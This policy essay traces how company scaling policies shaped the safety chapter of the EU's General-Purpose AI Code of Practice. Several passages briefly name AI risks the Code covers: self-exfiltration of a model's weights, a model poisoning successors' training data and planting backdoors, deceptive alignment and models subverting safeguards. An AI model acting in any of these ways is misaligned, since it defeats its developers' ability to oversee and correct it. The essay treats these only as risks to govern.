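# Developer scaling policies as the model for the EU's general-purpose AI Code of Practice

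## The AI Act's rules for the largest models and the company policies that came first

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a set of voluntary commitments for companies that develop large AI models and offer them in the European Union. It is meant to help them comply with the EU's AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689). The European Commission published the code on 10 July 2025, after about a year of drafting led by thirteen independent experts. The Act's rules for these models began to apply a few weeks later.

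Two of the Code's three chapters, on transparency and copyright, are for every developer of a general-purpose model. The Safety and Security chapter is for the few developers with the most capable models. A developer that signs it (a signatory) promises to write a safety framework, define levels of risk before its models reach them, and send a report on each model to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these companies. Some developers already had policies of roughly this kind. Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, published its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in September 2023, and OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta later published their own versions. Observers disagree about whether the chapter gave good practice the force of law or let the industry set its own standards. Judging this requires knowing what the law demanded before the Code was written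 and what the companies had already promised.

### Models with systemic risk

The AI Act treats AI systems, such as a chatbot or a program that sorts job applications, separately from the general-purpose models inside them. A general-purpose model can competently do many different tasks, and other companies can build products on it. That definition is hard to apply to borderline cases, so the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) give a rule of thumb. A model probably qualifies if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps on a computer) and it can generate language, or images or video from text. A model that only plays chess or only forecasts the weather does not qualify, however much computation its training took.

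A company that develops a model and puts it on the EU market under its own name is the model's "provider", wherever the company is based. Article 53 requires providers to keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, have a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training content. Open-source models are exempt from some of these duties unless they fall into the Act's most demanding class, models with systemic risk.

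Article 51 puts a model in that class if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has them if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, a hundred times the rule-of-thumb threshold for general-purpose models. The Commission can also designate a model with equivalent capabilities or impact, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. In July 2025, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET, 2025) named GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Grok 3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet among the models in the class.

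The threshold covers the computation used to make the model more capable before release, including fine-tuning and the production of private synthetic data. If a provider generates a hundred synthetic samples and trains on the best ten, the computation for all hundred counts. Safety testing does not count because it doesn't make the model more capable. Estimates may be off by up to 30 percent. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. Because companies reserve computing capacity long before training starts, the Commission expects them to make the estimate before the main training run begins.

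A provider may argue that its model, despite its size, poses no systemic risk, but it bears the burden of proof, and its duties continue while the Commission considers the argument. The Commission does not accept safeguards, whether built or planned, as grounds for leaving the class, because in its reading the underlying risk remains and needs managing. Under Anthropic's policy, the company likewise had to establish what a model could do for someone with bad intentions before judging whether the safeguards were good enough.

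Prović (2025), in *From Code to Compliance*, a policy brief written with Lisa Soder for the think tank Interface, reports that the Code's drafters had five to fifteen providers in mind, while the 10^25 threshold would have covered about 33 models at the time. Prović, who works at the AI Office, calls this a notable discrepancy. It is smaller than it looks, because one figure counts companies and the other counts models, and a large developer has several models. But the threshold is still a crude proxy for the most advanced models, since training gets cheaper and more efficient every year and the models that count as most advanced keep changing. The Commission can adjust the threshold by delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation, without reopening the Act.

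### Four duties and a gap

Providers of models with systemic risk have four duties on top of the ordinary ones. *Article 55* sets them out in its first paragraph:

- to evaluate the model with standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art, which includes adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave) to find and reduce systemic risks;
- to assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at EU level, and their sources, whether they come from developing the model, from putting it on the market or from its use;
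- to track and document serious incidents and report them, with possible corrective measures, to the AI Office without undue delay;
- to keep an adequate level of cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure.

The Commission has clarified that serious incidents include the theft of a model's parameters and "self-exfiltration", in which a model copies its own parameters out of the company's control. It also dates a model's life from the start of the large pre-training run and treats every later version by the same provider as the same model. Providers must therefore assess and mitigate risks from the start of that run until the model goes out of use, so a single round of tests before launch would not be enough.

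The paragraph sets no level of risk above which a provider must stop, does not list the dangers to test for, and does not mention a safety framework. Prović writes that the Act itself mandates such a framework, but the word does not appear in Article 55. The closest text is a recital (one of the explanatory paragraphs at the head of an EU law), which gives risk-management policies as an example of how to assess and mitigate risks. The framework and its risk tiers come from the Code. The legislators left the chapter's structure open, which matters for any argument about where that structure came from.

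They did so on purpose, because detailed rules for a technology that changes every few months would be out of date before they applied. Vague rules, however, leave companies unsure how to comply. EU law usually deals with this through technical standards, which European standards bodies such as CEN and CENELEC write after a law has passed. That takes years, and the rules for general-purpose models were due to apply only a year after the Act came into force. Article 56 therefore provides for codes of practice to be used until standards are ready. The AI Office encourages and facilitates the drafting, may bring in outside experts and interested parties, and has to make sure, together with the AI Board of member-state representatives, that the codes cover at least the duties in Articles 53 and 55. If no code was ready by 2 August 2025, the Commission could write common rules itself and apply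 them to every provider, so companies that wanted a say in the details had good reason to take part.

Recital 116 adds that codes should reflect the state of the art, take account of "international approaches", help to establish a taxonomy of systemic risks, and focus on specific measures for assessing and mitigating those risks. In 2024, most published measures of this kind were in documents written by the companies themselves.

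### What a signature gives

Commentators often overstate the legal effect of signing. CSET, in its article on the Safety and Security chapter, called the "presumption of conformity" a strong incentive to sign and said it means regulators will assume that adherence demonstrates compliance. The phrase is a legal term from EU product law, where a manufacturer that follows the right technical standard is presumed to comply with the law behind it, and an authority that disagrees has to show why.

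The AI Act gives a presumption of conformity to providers that comply with harmonised standards, but not to those that follow codes. Under Articles 53(4) and 55(2), providers "may rely on codes of practice" to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard exists. Compliance with a European harmonised standard (one that a European standards body adopts at the European Commission's request) grants the presumption, so far as the standard covers the duty in question. Providers that use neither route must show "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission then assesses. The Commission's guidelines explicitly draw the same contrast and describe a code as a temporary tool until standards arrive.

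Under Article 56, the AI Office and the Board assess whether a code is adequate. *The European Union's AI code of practice* (Marcelin and Apraxine, 2025), a briefing for members of the European Parliament, reports that they published their favourable assessment on 1 August 2025. That assessment makes the Code an accepted way of demonstrating compliance, but the Code's own objectives state that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance. The Commission could therefore in principle find that a provider had breached Article 55 even though it had followed the Code in full. If the provider disputed that finding, the Court of Justice of the EU would have the last word on what the Act means.

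Article 56 also allows the Commission to approve a code through an implementing act, giving it "general validity" within the Union, unless a committee of member-state experts votes the draft down by qualified majority. CSET wrote as though this were a normal step in the process. Approval would not change the text of Article 55(2), which attaches its presumption to standards. The Act does not spell out what general validity would mean for a company that had not signed the code.

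The benefits of signing the Code depend mostly on how the European Commission has said it will treat signatories. The Commission has said that it will focus enforcement on whether they keep to the Code. It has also promised them more trust, and patience with those that could not put every measure in place at once. When it sets a fine, it may count the commitments they have carried out as a mitigating factor. In day-to-day supervision, these benefits may feel much like the presumption that CSET described, but they have a weaker legal basis. A presumption would come from the statute, whereas most of these promises come from guidelines and web pages that do not bind the courts and that the Commission can revise.

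A provider can also sign only some chapters of the Code, but it loses the benefit of signing for the chapters it skips. The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists xAI, the developer of the Grok models, as a signatory of the Safety and Security chapter alone, so xAI has to show by other means that it meets the duties on transparency and copyright. A signatory may withdraw at any time.

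A company that refuses to sign the Code is still bound by every duty in the Act. It must report to the AI Office the measures it has taken and explain how they meet those duties. The European Commission suggests doing this with a gap analysis that compares those measures with the ones in the Code. The company may also face more requests for information (formal demands for documents or answers) and for access to its models, because the AI Office knows less about what it is doing. The Commission maintains, correctly, that the Code creates no new legal obligations and extends none. But a company that explains its compliance by comparison with the Code is working to the Code's standard whether or not it signed, so it matters who set that standard.

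### How Anthropic's policy worked

Article 55 leaves providers to decide how to judge whether a model is too dangerous to release or continue training. A scaling policy is a developer's published method for making that judgement, based on a conditional promise. The developer describes in advance a capability that would make its present safeguards inadequate, says what safeguards it would then need, and promises to hold off on release or further training until it has them. The name comes from "scaling", the practice of making models more capable by training them with more computation and data.

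Version 2.2 of Anthropic's RSP took effect on 14 May 2025 and was in force when the experts finished the Code. (Anthropic rewrote the policy as version 3.0 in February 2026.) Version 2.2 started from **capability thresholds** in two areas. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, the thresholds depended on how much a model could help people with a given level of skill and resources make and use such a weapon. For AI research, a model reached the lower threshold if it could do the whole job of a junior Anthropic researcher who works only remotely, and the higher one if it could dramatically speed up AI progress. Anthropic said it was also watching cyber operations, but it set no formal threshold for them.

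Each threshold came with **required safeguards**. Deployment safeguards protect against misuse through the company's own products, and security safeguards protect against theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Anyone with the weights and enough hardware could run the model without the company's protections. A model that crossed the lower CBRN threshold needed stronger safeguards of both kinds. A model that crossed the lower research threshold needed stronger security and a written case that identified the main risks from a model pursuing goals of its own and explained how Anthropic had reduced them to an acceptable level.

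Anthropic grouped these safeguards into numbered sets called **AI Safety Levels (ASLs)**, loosely modelled on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous pathogens. In the first version of the policy, the number described the model. From version 2.0, in October 2024, it described the safeguards, so saying that a model ran under the ASL-3 standard no longer implied knowing exactly how dangerous it was. ASL-2 was the baseline for all of Anthropic's models. The ASL-3 deployment standard required protections that would withstand persistent attempts to misuse the dangerous capability. The ASL-3 security standard required protecting the weights against most attackers, including criminal groups and corporate spies, but not the most capable state programmes. Version 2.2 narrowed the security standard somewhat by no longer requiring protection against the best-placed insiders, meaning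 employees who had, or could ask for, access to the systems that process the weights. Anthropic had written only an outline for ASL-4 and said that the details would follow.

Anthropic tested models in two stages. It first checked whether a new model was notably more capable than the last one to go through a full assessment. The policy defined this as either a fourfold increase in "effective compute", which combines the amount of computation with improvements in how efficiently developers use it, or six months' worth of accumulated fine-tuning and similar improvements. If the model met either condition, Anthropic ran a comprehensive assessment. Staff worked out how an attacker might use the capability in question to cause a catastrophe and built tests around those routes. They tested versions of the model that had not been trained to refuse harmful requests, assuming that some attackers would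 get round the refusals or steal the weights. They also tried to predict whether a model that fell just short of the capability might reach it after a few more months of improvements.

The results went into an internal document, the Capability Report, with a recommendation. After comment from people inside and outside the company, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversaw the policy, decided whether the evidence showed that the model was far enough below the thresholds. They also informed the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which could elect some of the board's members. If the evidence fell short, Anthropic had to treat the model as needing the higher standard of safeguards. A second document, the Safeguards Report, then set out the case that the stronger protections were in place and worked, and went through the same people. Anthropic promised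 to publish summaries of both reports.

Finally, Anthropic had to decide whether to **deploy the model or hold it back**. It could deploy a model that was below the thresholds, or above one of them with the required safeguards in place. If a model had crossed a threshold and the safeguards were not ready, Anthropic could use interim measures that gave the same degree of assurance. If it could not do that, it had to restrict the model, for instance by withdrawing it or replacing it with an older one, and if security fell short, it might have to delete the weights. It also committed not to train more capable models until its security had caught up.

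Anthropic had to use this procedure eight days after version 2.2 took effect, when it released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025 under the ASL-3 standards. It had not applied those standards to any earlier model. Anthropic could not rule out that Opus 4 had crossed the lower CBRN threshold, as it had done for every earlier model, though it had not concluded that the model had crossed it. It did rule out the higher threshold, and it released the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 under ASL-2. The episode is decent evidence that the policy could affect a release, but weaker evidence that it could stop one, because the safeguards were ready when Anthropic wanted to launch.

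A footnote in Anthropic's policy covered the possibility that a competitor would cross a threshold without comparable safeguards. Anthropic reserved the right to lower its own requirements in that event, reasoning that it would add little to the danger, and promised to say so openly and to press the US government to act. Defenders can point out that one company's restraint does little good if a careless rival sells the same capability. Still, the firmness of Anthropic's promise depended partly on how its rivals behaved, and Anthropic's own leadership judged both.

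### The Seoul commitments and the other companies

Governments took up the idea within a year. On 21 May 2024, at the AI summit that the British and South Korean governments hosted in Seoul, sixteen companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu. Each promised to publish a safety framework in time for the next summit, in France in February 2025. In the framework, the company had to set out the thresholds at which a severe risk would become intolerable unless adequately mitigated, explain how it would keep its models within those thresholds, and say what it would do if it could not. The companies agreed that in the extreme case they would not develop or deploy the model at all. They also promised to assign internal responsibility for the framework and to disclose how outsiders,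 such as governments and academics, took part in the risk assessment.

The commitments left almost all of the substance to the companies, each of which chose which risks to cover and set its own thresholds. No government had the power to check the frameworks, and a company that missed the deadline faced only embarrassment. But governments on several continents had now endorsed a format that a few developers had tried, which made it one of the "international approaches" that the drafters of an EU code were supposed to consider.

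Two of the best-known policies were older than the summit. OpenAI published a trial version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, three months after Anthropic's policy. It rated each model's risk as low, medium, high or critical in four categories: cybersecurity, CBRN, persuasion and model autonomy. OpenAI would deploy a model only if its score after safeguards was medium or lower, and continue developing it only if that score was high or lower. In April 2025, during the last months of drafting the Code, OpenAI revised the framework. It kept only the high and critical levels and narrowed the tracked categories to biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, dropping persuasion. It also added a provision, much like Anthropic's footnote, for cases where a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

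Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published its Frontier Safety Framework four days before the Seoul summit. Instead of safety levels, the framework defined "Critical Capability Levels" in autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine-learning research. These are the points at which a model without extra safeguards might pose a heightened risk of severe harm. DeepMind aimed to test models early enough to have a response ready before they reached one of these levels. A February 2025 revision added an approach to deceptive alignment, the possibility that a model might deliberately undermine human control.

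Meta was the last of the four to publish, releasing its Frontier AI Framework in February 2025, in the days before the French summit. Its method worked in the opposite direction, starting with catastrophic outcomes in cybersecurity and in chemical and biological weapons, working back to the scenarios that could cause them, and asking whether its model would uniquely enable someone to carry one out. If so, and if Meta could not mitigate the risk, it would stop development. If the model gave significant help but fell short of that, Meta would not release it. The word "uniquely" matters because the existence of other tools that offer the same help counts in favour of release, and a company that gives away its models' weights cannot take them back.

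By early 2025 the largest Western developers had policies with the same basic structure. They named dangers, set capability thresholds in advance, and described how models would be tested and what would follow if a model crossed a threshold. They differed on which dangers counted, how often to test, and what would happen if a competitor moved first. The practice behind these policies was often weak. In July 2025 CSET, drawing on recent assessments of company risk management, reported that almost no companies had defined acceptable levels of risk, and that fewer than half of the firms in one review had reported substantive testing for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale harms such as biological or cyber terrorism.

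## How the Code was drafted, September 2024 to July 2025

By autumn 2024, the scaling policies were the most developed published account of when a model is too dangerous. The AI Office appointed thirteen independent experts to chair four working groups, and they had to decide how much of that account to use. Nine of them wrote the safety part and are named on the cover of the final text (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*, 2025). Matthias Samwald, an AI researcher in Vienna, chaired the group on risk assessment. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, chaired the group on technical safeguards. Marietje Schaake, a former Dutch member of the European Parliament, chaired the group on how companies govern risk internally. The fourth group handled transparency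 and copyright.

According to *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*, by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, the AI Office first intended to draft the Code behind closed doors but changed course after public and political pressure. It then chose the chairs for their expertise and independence, which included having no financial interests in the field.

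It also opened the process to nearly anyone who applied. A first consultation, which closed in September 2024, drew 427 submissions, and about a thousand people attended the opening meeting on 30 September. Academics and individual experts made up more than two-thirds of the attendees, industry 21 percent and model providers 4 percent. The providers also had their own workshops. The European Audiovisual Observatory's *First draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* dates one of these to 23 October 2024, three weeks before the first draft was available.

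### The first draft

The chairs published the first draft on 14 November 2024, and it already had the main structure of the final chapter. A provider of a model with systemic risk would write a Safety and Security Framework, setting out its policies for managing risk, and a Safety and Security Report, with the results of its risk assessment and the safeguards it had put in place. In the framework, it would define tiers of severity for each risk, including at least one at which the risk would be "intolerable absent appropriate safeguards". It would also have to set conditions under which it would not release a model.

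The drafters wanted independent experts to help evaluate models before and after release, but asked participants to help define who would qualify. The six listed systemic risks were cyber offence, CBRN weapons, loss of control, automated AI research, persuasion and manipulation, and large-scale discrimination. The Decoder's *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large scale models* highlighted a stricter requirement that providers notify the EU two weeks before training a model above the 10^25 threshold.

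The chairs left much of the rest blank, with open questions throughout the text, including how to define the tiers. CSIS pointed out that defining them was hard because frontier AI lacks the measurable and widely accepted ideas of intolerable risk that aviation and energy have. Participants had two weeks to comment.

### The second draft

The chairs received 354 responses and had three weeks between the deadline and the next version. The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), published on 19 December, was much more specific and attached "key performance indicators", mostly percentage targets, to many commitments.

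The framework now had to cover every later commitment on systemic risk. For each risk it identified, a signatory would describe and justify a set of tiers, at least one of them unacceptable. It would match each tier to safeguards or state that none yet existed. It could define the tiers by model capabilities, harmful scenarios or expected harm. Where possible, the tiers were to use "a fixed and comparable scale across Signatories", so that one company's unacceptable tier would mean roughly the same as another's. The signatory also had to estimate when it would reach each tier.

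The report became the Model Report, one for each model. It had to compare the risk with and without safeguards, explain the decision to release, and state the conditions under which its conclusions would stop holding. The chairs dropped the first draft's requirement that the report match the documents the company used internally for the same decision. Some respondents had warned that if internal papers went to a regulator, legal departments would want to approve research on systemic risk before staff could begin it. That worry is plausible, but the change made it harder for a regulator to check whether the company reasoned as it claims, because a company writing a report for the regulator has more room to make its reasoning look better than it was.

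Outside evaluation produced the sharpest disagreement. Providers told the chairs that there were too few qualified assessors for a strict mandate and that the rule could in effect become pre-approval. Other participants insisted on mandatory testing before release. The chairs settled on requiring outside assessors for a given risk unless the signatory had the expertise to do the work itself and could show that its model added no risk beyond models already on the EU market. If a signatory searched in good faith and found nobody qualified, it could rely on its own assessment and explain why. It could also disagree with the assessors if it recorded the disagreement in the Model Report.

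The list of risks fell to five. Automated AI research became part of "loss of human oversight", and large-scale illegal discrimination stayed on the list. The AI Office added a note that the list might belong in its own guidelines instead, because systemic risk has to mean the same thing for every provider, including those that do not sign the Code.

### The third draft

The second draft drew 336 responses. Industry lobbyists complained that many of the commitments were too prescriptive, that some duplicated each other, and that the Code would lock in safety practices that were still changing quickly. The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), published in March, had 16 commitments for models with systemic risk and dropped the performance indicators. The chairs said that readers should not expect the indicators to return and that the reporting commitments had been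 sharpened instead.

The framework now had to include "systemic risk acceptance criteria", the rules for deciding whether a risk is tolerable. The tiers became one part of these criteria and had to be measurable, but they were mandatory only for the risks on the Code's own list. The chairs also removed the comparable scale, correctly explaining in the third draft's notes on changes that it contradicted the freedom they had given signatories to define tiers in different ways. Instead, the criteria had to align with best practices endorsed by recognised international bodies or expert groups, or with guidance from the AI Office where it existed.

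The chairs gave two partial examples of a tier but warned that they were not endorsing the content. In the first, the unacceptable tier was a model that could fully automate cyberattacks on the scale of a well-resourced state organisation, at no more than the cost of human experts. Before a model reached this tier, the developer would need security at level 4 on a scale devised by RAND, an American research organisation. The chairs noted that such security does not yet exist. In the second example, on loss of control, the tier was a model that sabotages later models by poisoning their training data and planting backdoors. No safeguard would make this tier acceptable, so the developer had to keep its models from ever reaching it.

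The chairs narrowed the forecasts from whole tiers to dangerous capabilities, because respondents had argued that a model's capabilities are easier to predict than outcomes such as widespread economic damage. The chairs also replaced fixed six-monthly re-evaluations with more flexible triggers.

The March draft, however, tightened the requirement for outside evaluation. Signatories would obtain independent external assessments before release "unless the model can be deemed sufficiently safe". Under the December draft, a signatory with enough in-house expertise needed outside assessors only if it could not show that its model added no new risk. The Model Report kept its two main parts, the results of the assessment and the justification for release.

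The biggest loss was in the list of risks, which now had four entries (CBRN, cyber offence, harmful manipulation and loss of control). Discrimination had moved to a second list of risks for possible consideration. A signatory had to consider a risk on that list only if it could reasonably foresee that its model would pose the risk, and if the risk was specific to the model's high-impact capabilities.

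### The final text

The chairs finished more than two months after the Act's deadline of 2 May 2025. The safety chapter now had ten commitments instead of 16, mostly because the chairs had merged some of them. For instance, the regular review of whether a framework was still adequate became part of the commitment on frameworks, and protection for staff who report risks became part of the one on internal responsibility.

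The chairs also removed the separate commitment on outside evaluation and moved the subject to an appendix on model evaluations. They narrowed its scope from independent assessment of systemic risk as a whole to independent testing of the model. Outside testing remained the default, with exemptions for models similar to ones already shown to be safe and for signatories that looked for a qualified evaluator and could not find one. The chairs kept the framework, the Model Report and the tiers that each signatory defines for itself, now mainly in terms of capabilities. They also kept the four listed risks, under the name "specified systemic risks", but strengthened the process for finding others. Signatories have to compile a list of further risks, including risks to fundamental rights and to society as a whole, and work out which of them are systemic.

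### How the company format got in

The first draft already included a framework and a report, so these must have come from the chairs, the September consultation, or the early meetings rather than from comments on a draft. The published record does not show which, but it does contain several direct references to outside models.

Two of these are general. The opening statements to the second and third drafts list what informed the chairs, including "international approaches", "industry best practice", and the expertise and experience of providers. The drafting principles cite standards from AI safety institutes as an example of an international approach. Article 56 of the Act required the drafters to take such approaches into account, so mentioning them is better evidence that the drafters followed the Act than that they borrowed from any particular approach.

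These passages cite the Seoul commitments by name on only one narrow point. Both drafts required a signatory to disclose whether outsiders, such as governments, have a say in its decisions to develop or release a model, and both cited Outcome 3.VIII of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments as the precedent. The chairs stressed that a company had to disclose whether it gave outsiders a say, but did not have to give them one.

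Both drafts required signatories to keep their frameworks at the state of the art by taking into account "other Frameworks or similar" publicly available policies. In December 2024 that could only mean documents such as Anthropic's RSP and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. One performance indicator in the second draft compared a framework's rigour, breadth and depth with those of frameworks from providers with similar risks. So the chairs knew the company policies, regarded them as the same kind of document they were requiring, and expected signatories to learn from them.

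Company practice also helped to shape the list of risks. When the chairs selected risks for the second draft, one consideration was "established practice", meaning that work by some providers, scientists or others had already shown that aspects of the risk could be assessed. This favoured risks that companies had already learned to test for. The chairs also considered whether major international reports recognised a risk and whether it could cause rapid or irreversible harm.

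Apart from these references, the drafts only resemble company documents, though sometimes closely. The first draft's phrase about risk that is intolerable without safeguards is nearly the wording that companies agreed to at Seoul. The second draft suggested reassessing a model during training at every two- to four-fold increase in effective compute. OpenAI's first framework had promised tests at every doubling, and Anthropic's policy used a fourfold increase as one of its triggers for a full assessment. The match with both ends of the draft's range may be a coincidence, but it looks like the drafters consulted both documents. Google DeepMind's first framework, which aimed to test at every sixfold increase, fell outside the range.

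The second draft also expressed the logic of a scaling policy as a formula: if a model has capability X, the signatory puts safeguards Y in place and uses indicators Z to track them. Policy researchers were already calling the company policies "if-then commitments".

*Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice*, a report published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, tested the resemblance more systematically. For each measure in the third draft's 16 safety commitments, it collected matching passages from the public documents of more than a dozen companies. A match shows that some company had already written down something similar, but not where the drafters got the idea, because both texts may draw on a third.

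The chairs drew on sources other than developers' scaling policies. They wrote that their main aim for the second draft's risk-assessment commitments was to follow existing risk-management standards, and the sequence they used (identify the risk, analyse it, evaluate it) is standard in that field. They took their model for dividing responsibility inside a company from the internal-audit profession, and their security levels from RAND.

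Some of the Code's drafters also had personal connections to others working on AI policy. Markus Anderljung, a vice-chair of the governance group, works at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation that had studied and promoted rules for frontier developers. In 2023 he co-wrote a proposal for such rules with staff of several AI companies. Nitarshan Rajkumar, a vice-chair of the group on technical safeguards, had advised the British government on AI in the period when it began holding AI summits. The field is small, so the format could spread through such connections without anyone copying a document.

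The most likely account is that companies invented the format, governments endorsed it at Seoul, and experts who knew both wrote it into the Code, fitting it into a conventional risk-management process. This is an inference, because the record shows that the drafters consulted company policies as a class, but not that they took a particular provision from a particular company.

### The providers' workshops

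If the format came partly from industry, industry's influence on the details matters too. The European Commission's notice *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024) described each draft as reflecting the views of participants in both the working groups and the provider workshops. Providers, about 4 percent of the participants, therefore had a separate channel to the drafters. CSIS predicted in November 2024 that the frankest exchanges would take place in the workshops, making the working groups "potentially less relevant", and that providers' feedback would carry particular weight because they would have to implement the measures.

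Two campaign groups that monitor lobbying, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, made this their central complaint in April 2025. They argued that the largest American technology companies could put their case to the chairs directly, while civil society groups mostly sat in large online meetings with little chance to speak. The chairs had been open about the workshops, listing them in their opening statements among the main features of the process. There was also a practical reason to hold them, since a measure on securing model weights is hard to write well without asking the few companies that have such weights to secure. The member states and Parliament had their own meetings with the chairs. Other participants could comment in writing on every draft, but one written comment among several hundred is less effective than a conversation.

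Between the first draft and the third, the chairs removed the match with internal documents, the performance indicators, the comparable scale and the six-monthly cycle. Each change gave companies more room. The notes usually attribute changes to "stakeholder feedback" or "some respondents", which could mean anyone, so these changes can't be traced to the workshops. The second draft names providers as the source of a major objection only in its passage on outside assessment. Providers won exceptions there in December but faced a stricter rule in March. That is some evidence against the strongest version of the complaint, that the companies dictated the outcome.

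### Pressure from outside the process

In late March 2025 a group of members of the European Parliament wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, to object that the third draft made it largely voluntary to assess risks to fundamental rights and democracy. The group included Brando Benifei, one of Parliament's two lead negotiators on the AI Act. They thought the Code was reinterpreting a law that elected legislators had agreed. The Act gave them some support, because its definition of systemic risk mentions negative effects on fundamental rights and on society as a whole. It also gave the chairs some support, because the definition covers only risks specific to high-impact capabilities, and a fairly weak model can discriminate. The final text partly addressed the members' objection by requiring a search for further risks, but it did not return discrimination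 to the main list.

The American government wanted lighter regulation. Vice-President JD Vance warned against excessive regulation at the Paris AI summit in February. In April, Bloomberg reported that the US mission to the EU had written to the Commission and several European governments to oppose adopting the Code in its current form. The Commission confirmed receiving the letter, and the drafting continued.

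In the last push before the Code was published, the heads of more than forty European companies, including Airbus, the chip-equipment maker ASML and the French AI developer Mistral, published an open letter on 3 July 2025 asking the Commission to pause the AI Act for two years. Most of these companies use AI models but do not build the largest ones, so they objected more to the Act as a whole, including its rules for high-risk systems, than to the Code's safety chapter. They argued that companies could not prepare for rules that were still unclear, and the late Code was a fair example. A Commission spokesman said the next day that there would be no pause or grace period, and the Commission published the Code on 10 July.

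## Risk tiers and the decision to proceed

After the drafters dropped a common scale, each signatory had to define its own risk tiers, and the final text regulates how it does this. In Commitment 4 of the Safety and Security chapter, which deals with systemic risk, Measure 4.1 covers how a signatory decides whether a risk is acceptable, and Measure 4.2 covers what it may then do with the model. Measure 1.1(2)(c), in the commitment on frameworks, also requires each signatory to forecast when it will have a model more dangerous than any it has now.

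### How a signatory decides that a risk is acceptable

A signatory comes to Commitment 4 with a list of risks: the four specified ones and any others it has identified. Under Measure 4.1, as Samwald and colleagues wrote it, the signatory defines tiers for each risk on the list, and the tiers have to meet these conditions:

- They describe capabilities, meaning what the model can do. The signatory may add estimates of the risk, the model's propensities (how it tends to behave) or other suitable metrics.
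- They are measurable.
- They include at least one tier that the model has not reached.

A signatory must use tiers for the four specified risks, but may use another criterion for any other risk that tiers don't suit.

Capabilities are a sensible basis for risk tiers because a developer can test them before release. But the harm a model does also depends on things the developer can't test, such as who gets access to it and how well the authorities respond. Capability tiers work least well for loss of control, where the danger depends at least as much on how a model tends to behave as on what it can do. A model that could sabotage its successors but never tries to is less worrying than one that has tried. The Code allows signatories to take these propensities into account but does not require it, even for loss of control.

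Requiring a tier that the developer's model has not yet reached keeps the developer from running out of thresholds. If a company's current model has already reached its top tier, the company has decided nothing in advance about the next model. But this condition is weaker than the one in the second draft, which required at least one unacceptable tier. A signatory can now write a framework in which every tier is tolerable with the right safeguards, as long as there is always a tier its model has not reached.

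A model that reaches a tier for a dangerous capability can still pass if its safeguards are good enough. The signatory's framework outlines the safeguards it would need at each tier. The signatory also has to explain how it uses the tiers to decide whether risk is acceptable, and justify why that method keeps it acceptable, both for each risk and for the model's systemic risk as a whole. The overall decision matters because a model could be only just inside the limit on several risks at once. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy had no overall assessment of this kind. Each threshold had its own required safeguards, and a model that met all of them could be released.

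The signatory then applies its criteria with a safety margin, which has to allow for several problems. The model may become more capable after the assessment. The assessment may be wrong, perhaps because testers failed to draw out everything the model could do (under-elicitation), and similar assessments may have a poor record. People may get round the safeguards or switch them off, or the model may subvert them.

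Measure 4.1 requires only that the safety margin be appropriate for the risk, so the signatory chooses its form as well as its size. In engineering, by contrast, a safety margin is usually a number, such as the multiple of its expected load that a lift cable can hold. The signatory must explain its margin in the Model Report, along with the foreseeable conditions under which its reasoning would no longer hold. The AI Office can therefore see how much room for error the company believes it has left and ask why it did not leave more.

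### Forecasting the next tier

Stronger safeguards take a long time to build. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) estimated that the ASL-3 security standard alone would require roughly 5 to 10 percent of the company's employees. A developer that waits until a model crosses the threshold to start hiring will not have the safeguards ready in time.

Measure 1.1(2)(c) requires a signatory to estimate, for each risk with tiers, when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its existing models has reached. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and it can draw on surveys and aggregate forecasts. Providers can also produce estimates together. The signatory has to give its reasons, including its assumptions and uncertainties, and use its best efforts to gather relevant evidence from models already on the market.

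The forecast covers all of the company's models. If its best model has reached the second tier for cyber offence, the company estimates when it will have a model beyond that tier, even if it is about to launch a small model that has not reached the first.

Anthropic's forecasts under version 2.2 were informal estimates of how much a particular model's test results might improve before the next full round of testing, so they were more like a safety margin than a timeline.

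An appendix to the same policy does give growth rates that could inform a timeline. Anthropic estimated there that the computation used to train leading models had grown 4.2-fold a year since about 2018. It estimated a further 2.8-fold gain a year from better algorithms and, informally, a 3-fold gain from improvements after training. Multiplied together, these give growth in effective compute of about 35-fold a year. At that rate, a fourfold increase, which was one of the triggers for a full assessment, takes a little under five months. To forecast when a model will reach a dangerous capability, the company would also need to know how effective compute translates into, say, skill at producing a pathogen. That is much harder to establish, so an honest forecast under the Code will often be a wide range.

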